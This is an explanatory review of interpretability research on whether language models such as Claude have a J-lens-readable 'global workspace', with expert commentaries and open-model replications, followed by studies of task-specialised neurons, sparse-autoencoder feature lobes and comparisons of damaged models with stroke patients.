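The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. It therefore did not detect the flower in the earlier example, where an early layer represents the flower as (0, 0, 1) and a later layer makes it readable by copying the third number into the first. The Jacobian includes this copying step, so it turns (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1). Without the rescaling step, the logits are 1 for "flower" (the first number) and 0 for "stone" (the second), which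 gives "flower" a probability of 73 per cent.

Averaging shrinks effects that occur in only one context. Suppose that in one text out of 100, the model also copies the third number into the second. A Jacobian from that text alone would give "stone" as much weight as "flower", but the average gives "stone" a weight of only 0.01.

The J-lens also covers words that the model might say much later, while the logit lens reads an activation as a guess at the next token. *J-Space* illustrates the logit lens with the open model Gemma 3 4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers shown favour continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only in the upper ones.

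There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so some combination of them could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that space. The J-lens has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to name. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so it could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

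### Three ranges of layers

The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through the model. They divided the model into a "sensory" range up to about layer 38, a workspace from there to about layer 92, and a "motor" range at the end.

In one test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", intermediate layers gave "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. The last few layers gave "edly", the token the model was about to write.

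| Measurement | Up to about layer 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of J-lens readouts | Mostly noise | Concepts, including some found in neither prompt nor output | The next token |
| How often the readout contains the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steep rise |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
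| How long the top token persists across positions | Near chance | Longest | Falls towards chance |

Comparing the arrangement of the J-lens vectors across layers using centred kernel alignment reveals three blocks of layers. The edges of these blocks look sharper in the plot than they are because only some layers were sampled. In some models, the transition is gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks. The late boundary differs from the four-stage hypothesis, in which the shift towards predicting particular next tokens begins around the middle of the model.

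All these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the lack of readable content in the early layers may be a fault of the tool, as it partly was with the logit lens in Llama-2. The J-lens uses an average linear effect, which is a cruder approximation when more layers lie between the activation and the output.

One experiment avoids the problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. Using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, they raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation moved from country B's towards country A's. In early layers, the activation moved gradually as α increased. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to country B's until α reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to country A's.

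This is the best evidence that something changes at that depth, because the measurement doesn't use the J-lens. It is weaker evidence for a workspace, since a series of nonlinear steps can sharpen the boundary between two categories without broadcasting anything. The mixed embeddings also never occur in ordinary text.

### Capacity and connections

To estimate how much the J-space holds, the researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the model and typically about 25 throughout the workspace range. These vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

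The researchers conclude that most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. The J-space's share is small partly because only 25 directions are counted. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 25 random directions would account for 0.5 per cent of the variance on average. Variance doesn't measure importance, so the causal tests matter more than this share.

Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, its J-space contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". At a given comma in a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. In lists from one category, nearly all 80 words appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the list switched to another category, the first category's words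 disappeared within a few items. The model seems to represent a category by activating many of its members.

A workspace must also broadcast its contents. The researchers fed individual directions into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of its output with that for random directions. In the workspace range, the MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to roughly ten times as strongly as random directions. It amplified the output directions of individual neurons in the preceding layer about as much as random directions.

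Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors between positions with unusual strength and accuracy. The researchers ablated the top 1 per cent of the workspace heads by this measure. In the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the 25 leading J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. Ablation had a much larger effect on the model's reports of implanted concepts. When the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to the activations for a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, ablating the heads cut the rate at which it named the concept from 54 to 9 per cent.

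### Swapping one concept for another

The causal tests swap two concepts in the J-space. The researchers measure how strongly an activation points along each concept's J-lens vector, switch the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the values for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the unstated first step with a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

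The vector for "spider" might contain part of the vector for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swapping the first step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8".

To test whether other directions could carry the same concept equally well, the researchers derived a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each direction into its J-space component, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space components produced the matching answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainders. The success rate for the remainders fell to 6 per cent when the researchers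 also held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of the remainders' effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

This is stronger evidence than the corresponding result for report. J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on what the model says, so we should expect them to change what it names, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they also serve as the intermediate steps of a calculation.

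A workspace should make one representation available to many operations. The researchers therefore applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that matched the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the J-lens finds the wrong directions for them.

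### Tasks that need the J-space

The theory also predicts that routine processing can bypass the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, asked several questions about it, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for each question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
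| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Results for eight passages followed this pattern. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in every task, but the model depended on it only in some. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still detect Spanish from the passage. This was also true when it was asked to name the language, yet in that task the swap changed its answer.

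In a second experiment, the model had to continue text with a fixed line width, a task that an earlier Claude model performs using a curved representation of character counts. The J-lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the number's first letter, the swap changed "F" to "S". The character count can therefore enter the J-space when a question requires it.

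For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply prevent it from saying its answer. Removing vectors over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but affected the prediction of ordinary text much less.

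They then tested the effect of ablation on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation barely affected sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, finding an answer in a passage, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, recalling facts without answer options and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

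Some of the difference may come from the length of the answer. A classification needs one token, while small errors can accumulate over a sonnet. But length can't explain the failure on two-step questions, which also have short answers.

It is harder to say in advance which tasks are automatic. A person taking a difficult exam would not call it automatic, yet the model could still answer MMLU questions after the ablation. The researchers suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, but the theory's prediction would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will require the J-space.

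Ablation also made the models' descriptions of their own experience more detached and mechanical. It did the same to their descriptions of imaginary people's experiences, so the effect isn't specific to self-reports.

### What the theory's authors accept

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, to respond. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark. They accept that the J-space, like the human workspace, is reportable, selective and limited, reaches many other parts of the system, and serves deliberate reasoning while routine processing continues without it. They find it especially interesting that this organisation emerged in training without anyone designing it.

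The first difference Dehaene and Naccache list is that all-or-none entry remains to be fully demonstrated. In a global workspace, contents should compete, so that one keeps another out, and a stimulus exactly at the threshold should sometimes enter and sometimes not. Anthropic added the experiment with mixed countries after their first draft, along with one in which holding a concept in mind moderately impaired mental arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache see these results as signs of limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

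The second difference is capacity. Twenty-five active concepts are many more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. The method may inflate the number by counting several words for one idea, and the later experiments with word lists support this explanation.

Third, Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts brain cells with a distinctive anatomy, denser in some regions than in others. The J-space has no dedicated neurons. Its directions share units with the model's other representations and differ from them in how the model uses them. The brain's representations might also overlap in this way, and Dehaene and Naccache cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex that hint at it, but they think physical constraints probably favoured specialised cells.

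The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops and remains active without any stimulus. A transformer has no such loops and no activity between inputs, although its successive layers can imitate some steps of a loop, and the text it generates becomes part of its input.

Their suggestions also led to a test relevant to the stage claim. The researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the J-lens vector for "France" in late workspace layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. In early workspace layers, the same ablation barely affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but when asked for a different country, the model answered "France" about five times as often. The representation of a concept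 therefore seems to have different functions at different depths, even within the middle layers.

In another proposed test, the model must learn that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space impairs this learning when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic published this response with two others as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one of the others, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, meaning the model can report them and reason with them flexibly. A stronger claim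 is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and sending the same information to all of them.

Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second. The model might have many accessible representations that reach later layers by unrelated routes. The J-lens selects directions with a large effect on the output, so finding that they also have unusually large effects inside the model doesn't by itself show that they share a mechanism. The heads that copy J-lens vectors could be such a mechanism, but their scores are averages, and each head might copy only part of the J-space.

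As for the third claim, nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules. Without them, it is unclear what broadcasting to every module would mean. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this and say they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Butlin and his co-authors remain highly uncertain whether language models have subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, hold that consciousness is simply entry into a workspace. The evidence about how the model is organised is the same on either view.

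### Tests on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but he takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain. Anthropic had shared a draft in advance, and Nanda repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The three built the lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens, because Anthropic's tests showed that ten texts work almost as well as 1,000.

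Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors weakly shifted what the model named in the expected direction. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Tests on multilingual text, misspellings and associations succeeded, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed. He says these failures could be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model. The blocks of layers were less distinct than in Claude. The middle range looked to him like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five in the whole model instead of three.

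Swapping the first step of a two-step question could change the answer even if the model never identified that step separately. Suppose the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus one for "capital city". Swapping France for China would then move the answer from Paris towards Beijing. In Claude, the earlier effect of swapping the first step counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the first step, so this part of the evidence for intermediate reasoning has not carried over. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy.

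In a new result from the replication, Qwen's J-lens readouts on ambiguous sentences contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", sometimes shortly before words such as "poem". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes. The tests used two hand-picked prompts for each kind of text, and Nanda describes the findings as preliminary.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie Bakouch reports further experiments on open models. He says that an AI agent ran them almost autonomously and wrote nearly all of the article, and that he is not an expert in the field, so the results need independent checks. A small Qwen model again had an early block of layers, a long middle block and a short late block. Two fits of the lens to the same model had almost identical geometry, with a similarity of about 0.997, while different models at matching depths had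 similarities of only about 0.5 to 0.7.

The most relevant experiment measured how long a small change to a layer continues to affect later tokens. If the middle layers keep information available for later use, the effect of a change there should last longer than the effect of a change elsewhere. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in one middle layer of a Qwen model was still 56 per cent as strong after 96 tokens as after 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens, it was only 26 per cent as strong, so the short texts gave too high an estimate of how long the effect lasts. The effect faded most slowly for changes to the earliest layers, followed by the middle layers and then the last ones.

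If this result holds, influence does not last longest in the middle layers. This weakens a literal comparison with human working memory more than it weakens the comparison with a workspace. A transformer can use attention to retrieve activations from any earlier position, so it has little need to keep a concept continuously active.

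## Neurons specialised by task, and the comparison with brain networks

A global workspace needs specialised processors to broadcast to, and the experiments on Claude did not establish that Claude has any. Neuroscientists have good evidence for such processors in people. Functional specialisation means that a part of the brain is much more involved in one kind of mental work than in others. Brain imaging shows which regions are active during a task, and brain damage shows which abilities fail without those regions. For example, damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair a person's language but leave formal reasoning intact.

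Comparisons with language models rely mainly on four brain networks, which are the ones used in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The language network processes words and sentences, mostly in the left hemisphere. Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT neuroscientist and co-author of that study, calls it "a glorified parser" that maps words to their meanings (*The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). The multiple-demand network takes part in many demanding tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code. The theory-of-mind network deals with what other people believe, want and feel, and the intuitive-physics network deals with how objects behave, such as whether a stack will fall over.

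### Lobes of sparse autoencoder features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for a similar division among sparse autoencoder features. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired in each 256-token block, using at most four blocks per document.

Their best measure of how far two features fire together was the phi coefficient:

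φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(N − a) b(N − b))

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. One feature fires in a of the N blocks and the other in b. If each fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would be expected to fire together in 10 by chance, which gives φ = 0. If they fire together in 60, φ is 0.56.

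A clustering algorithm then sorted the features into groups, or lobes, without any information about their directions. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for chat and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They grouped the features again by cosine similarity, and the new groups matched the lobes more closely than when the labels were shuffled, by 954 standard deviations. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it had not seen, it beat a classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

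These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship, because with 16,000 features even a weak one would be highly statistically significant. The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, because theories that derive geometry from word counts already predict that features for words from the same kind of document will point in similar directions. The lobes may therefore reflect the topics of documents rather than separate functions within the model. Li and colleagues did not disable a lobe to see what the model could no longer do.

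The researchers call their analogies playful and not meant to be precise. The brain analogy draws attention to groups of features as a possible unit of study between single features and whole layers, but it misleads readers who take "lobe" to mean a place. A brain lobe is a piece of tissue that a stroke can damage while sparing the rest, whereas the features in Gemma's lobes are directions in one activation space and can all draw on the same numbers in the residual stream. The researchers also chose how many lobes to look for.

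### Borrowing the localizer

The position of a brain network varies from person to person, so neuroscientists often find it in each participant with a localizer, a short test that compares brain responses to two conditions. For the language network, participants might read sentences in one condition and lists of made-up words in the other. The researchers then select the parts of the brain that respond more to the sentences and study those in further experiments.

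AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). According to Han and colleagues, the study found language-selective neurons and showed that they play a causal role in language tasks, but its results for reasoning were mixed. EPFL, the Swiss university behind the study, quotes the researchers comparing the damage from disabling these neurons to a stroke that severely impairs language but leaves everything else intact. GGBA's *EPFL researchers uncover language neurons in AI that echo the human brain* adds that some models seemed to have clusters for other abilities while others did not, and that the reason is unknown.

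A localizer selects neurons by their activity, which can differ from their effect on the model's output. A neuron might be active for every sentence without any later layer using its output. Another might determine the answers to both easy and hard sums but be equally active for both, so comparing average activity would miss it. The mixed results could therefore mean that some models lack specialised reasoning neurons, or that the contrasts failed to find them.

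### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They assembled 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is".

| Domain | Tasks | What they test | Example of a change |
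|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Agreement, word forms, categories of words | "that boy" becomes "those boys" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Arithmetic, logic, computer code, sequences | 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Floating, melting, bouncing, stability | A rubber duck in water becomes an iron chain |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Emotions, beliefs, goals, roles, norms | Ali won the competition becomes Ali lost it |

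The six open models were released in 2024 and early 2025 and have 24 to 123 billion parameters: two from Mistral, two from the Qwen2.5 family, OLMo-2-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Unlike mixture-of-experts models, none has built-in groups of neurons for different kinds of input. For each model, Han and colleagues used only problems for which it got both versions right, and left out any task where it did so on less than 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would get both versions right on 25 per cent of the pairs.

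For each task, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients, to rank every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. They kept the top 0.1 per cent, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

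The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. In every model, the same-domain overlap was higher, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps and set to form four groups came close to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match).

The most persuasive cases are those where the brain groups tasks differently from how they look. Computer code has words and a grammar, yet people read it mainly with the multiple-demand network, and in the models the code tasks shared neurons with arithmetic. Sums written in words also shared neurons with sums written in digits.

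### What chance would produce

The supplement confirms that the reported percentages are raw overlaps, so we can calculate the overlap expected by chance. Mistral-Small-24B has 1.31 million MLP neurons, and 0.1 per cent of them is 1,311. Two random sets of this size would share 1,311 × 0.001 ≈ 1.3 neurons out of about 2,621 distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.05 per cent. In general, if a proportion p of neurons is selected, the chance overlap is about p / (2 − p).

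An overlap of 3.0 per cent between domains is therefore about 60 times the overlap expected by chance, and 12.9 per cent is about 260 times. This baseline is a little too low because the selected neurons are concentrated in certain layers. But even if they all came from a quarter of the model, chance overlap would be only 0.2 per cent, and 3.0 per cent would still be 15 times that.

The next table compares chance overlap, calculated in this way, with the measured overlaps when the researchers selected more or fewer neurons.

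| Neurons selected | Chance | Different domains | Same domain | Ratio of same to different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 1.4 |

Tasks from different domains share fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but arithmetic and social reasoning still have far more neurons in common than two unrelated sets would. Nobody has established what the shared neurons do. They might do something that most of the tasks require, such as choosing between two options named in the prompt.

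The sets for tasks in the same domain are also mostly different. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two typical sets of equal size share about 23 per cent of their neurons, compared with about 6 per cent for tasks in different domains. Specialisation is clearest among the few neurons with the largest estimated effects and fades as the researchers include more, which suggests that neurons are specialised to different degrees rather than divided into four separate groups.

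### Disabling the neurons

Attribution patching only estimates effects, so Han and colleagues also intervened. While the model performed one task, they set the top neurons for a different task to the values those neurons would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones.

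| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on tasks from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

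Formal reasoning has most of the weight in the averages because its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. Its large loss of 32.0 points raises the overall figure to 25.9 points, compared with 19.1 if the four domains have equal weight. The difference between social reasoning tasks and other tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, or 0.15 when the researchers disabled other domains' neurons and tested social reasoning). The evidence for a social module is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a language or formal module.

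The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the neurons' values. The main method both removes information and supplies evidence for the wrong answer. If the prompt is "The keys on the table", for example, the neurons receive their values from "The key on the table", which pushes the model towards "is". Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation and zero ablation.

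| Domain | Values from the other version | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

All three methods still caused larger losses within the domain than elsewhere. But a stroke removes a region's contribution and doesn't make the region push towards a wrong answer, so the last two columns are more comparable to a stroke. In those columns, the model can still do most of these tasks quite well without the selected neurons. This resilience is partly to be expected, because the researchers disabled only one neuron in a thousand.

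Qwen2.5-32B wrote free-form answers to a question about a rubber band left in a hot car, each time with the top 5 per cent of one domain's neurons set to zero. Zeroing the language neurons made its grammar faulty but left its physics right, while zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in correct grammar. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence for separate systems, because the failures can't be explained by one task being harder. This is only one question, and the accuracy figures for all 46 tasks are better evidence.

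### Four groups of neurons in the same layers

The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. A layer there contains neurons for arithmetic, emotions and physics, mixed together and working in parallel. Disabling that layer would affect every domain, whereas a stroke can destroy one brain network and spare another.

Reordering a layer's MLP neurons, along with their weights, wouldn't change what the model computes, so a neuron's position within its layer has no significance. The similarity to the brain is therefore limited to which units take part in which tasks. It doesn't extend to spatial arrangement, which matters in the brain because neighbouring cells can connect through shorter fibres.

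Neurons for all four kinds of task appear at the same depths in the middle and late layers, so any stages there don't each handle one domain. Language neurons are the only ones that also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers, which Han and colleagues see as a sign that the model parses the input before reasoning about it.

The design of the prompts could also explain this. The researchers ranked neurons only at the last token, where a neuron can rank high only if its activity differs between the two versions of a prompt. In several language tasks, the last word changes, as in "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", so neurons can differ from the first layer onwards. The subtraction prompts "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" end in the same token, so neurons at that position cannot differ until attention has brought in the changed number. Unless the full prompts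 add the same closing words to the language tasks, early neurons are easier to find in those tasks regardless of what the model does first. Ranking neurons at every position would show how much early processing the last-token ranking misses.

### Is it the reasoning or the wording?

Tasks from one domain share vocabulary as well as reasoning, so the neurons they have in common might be responding to the topic rather than the reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and clustered the tasks by each measure instead of by neurons. The third column shows how strongly being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after accounting for that similarity.

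| Basis for comparison | Match with the four domains | Remaining effect of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of neurons | 0.78 | – |
| Sentence vectors (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Neuron overlap matches the domains best, and the domain effect stays significant in every case. The effect is much smaller for SBERT, which represents whole sentences and is the richest of the four measures. A measure that captured more of the meaning might reduce the effect further. The model's own middle-layer activations are the obvious candidate, but Han and colleagues used only its input embeddings, which contain no context.

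Some similarities between tasks have little to do with meaning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and a one-word answer. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so their shared neurons might represent grammatical number more than language in general. Most arithmetic tasks have a number as the answer, and neurons that promote number tokens would help with all of them. The sums in words partly check for this. A fuller check would put problems from different domains into a common template with the same possible answers.

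A further control used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, which got both versions right in 77 per cent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores are well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the full pattern appears only in models that can solve the problems.

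The control shows that similar wording alone is not enough to produce the pattern in any model. But GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models and was trained differently. The contrast is also smaller than the conclusion suggests. Tasks from the same domain overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks from different domains in GPT-2, compared with 3.5 times in Llama-3.1-70B. Comparing checkpoints of one large model from before and after it learns each task would remove the differences in size and design.

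*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared formal linguistic tasks, such as grammar and word forms, with functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Han and colleagues report that it found some separation, but object that the functional category combines abilities that are separate in the brain. Even GPT-2 separates language from the other abilities, so this broad division cannot show that a model has specialised reasoning systems. The finer division among functional abilities is more informative, and the evidence for it comes mainly from Han and colleagues' study.

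### Comparing damaged models with stroke patients

Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about these networks from patients. Lesion-symptom mapping relates the location of brain damage to the abilities a person has lost. If damage to one region regularly occurs with one kind of error, the region is probably necessary for avoiding it. The method is more than 150 years old and has a large literature on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

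In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged language model with patients, using a method they call the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM). Their database has 410 people with aphasia after a stroke, but only 214 had usable records for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test.

An automatic system sorted wrong answers into six types. For a picture of a sheep, "goat" is a semantic error and "sheeb" is a phonemic error, meaning that the sounds are wrong. The other types are mixed errors, unrelated words, unrecognisable words and no response. For each of 24 brain regions, a linear regression then used the proportions of these errors to predict how much damage a patient had there. Even in the best region, the predictions explained only 26 per cent of the variation between patients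 for picture naming and 21 per cent for sentence completion.

The model was LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, which accepts pictures as well as text and has 40 layers. Fridriksson and colleagues damaged one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by random factors:

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

Here ε is random noise around zero. They varied the layer, the proportion of weights altered and the strength of the noise, and gave each damaged version the same tests as the patients. After discarding versions that made almost no errors, or whose errors were almost all of one kind, they had 1,987 versions for picture naming and 2,228 for sentence completion.

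They used the regressions to predict a brain lesion from each version's errors. They found the five patients with the most similar errors, averaged those patients' real lesions, and correlated the average with the prediction. For comparison, they did the same with 2,000 random sets of five patients. The matched patients gave a higher correlation than the random baseline for 67.1 per cent of the versions in picture naming and 68.3 per cent in sentence completion.

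If matching made no difference, this would happen about half the time, so the 67 per cent should be compared with that baseline. The gains were also small. In picture naming, the correlation rose by 0.073 at the median but by only 0.013 on average, because large losses in a minority of cases cancelled most of the gains. In sentence completion, the median gain was 0.081 and the mean 0.071. The p-values are tiny, the largest around 10⁻²⁴, but they assume that the damaged versions are independent, although all are variants of one model compared with the same few hundred patients.

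A bigger problem is that the test would succeed with errors from almost any source. Suppose that patients who make more semantic errors tend to have more damage in a certain region, and we invent a patient with 60 per cent semantic errors. The regression will predict heavy damage in that region. The five real patients with the most similar errors will tend to have heavy damage there too, and the regression was fitted to data that included theirs. The prediction and the matched lesions agree because the regression works for people, and the language model supplies only the error proportions. Comparing the model's results with those from invented error profiles in the same range would show how much, if anything, the model adds.

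Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with another of their results. In people, semantic errors are associated with damage to a lower (ventral) brain pathway, and phonemic errors with damage to an upper (dorsal) one. The lesions predicted from the model's errors followed this pattern, but the researchers caution that the pattern may come from the patient data. They also note that they used only one model, two tests and English-speaking patients from a single research centre, and that errors in a person and in a model may not be comparable.

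Some of the damaged model's errors clearly differed from those of patients. The model made far fewer phonemic errors, probably because it works with tokens and never assembles a word from sounds. Under severe damage it often gave no response, which may reflect a general collapse rather than a failure to find a particular word.

The layer results require no projection into the brain and are more informative about the model. Semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20, while layers 1 to 5 tolerated damage better. This fits other evidence that middle layers represent meaning. The early layers' tolerance can be reconciled with Lad and colleagues' finding that models fail without their first layer, because deleting a layer removes its entire contribution, while random noise around zero partly averages out across many weights.

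The study has since appeared in the journal *Patterns*. In Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, Fridriksson says that the correspondence is between patterns of failure, not actual structures. The press release *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026) went further, claiming that the AI "failed like a human brain". Fridriksson heads and partly owns ALLT.AI, which holds patents related to the method, as the paper discloses.

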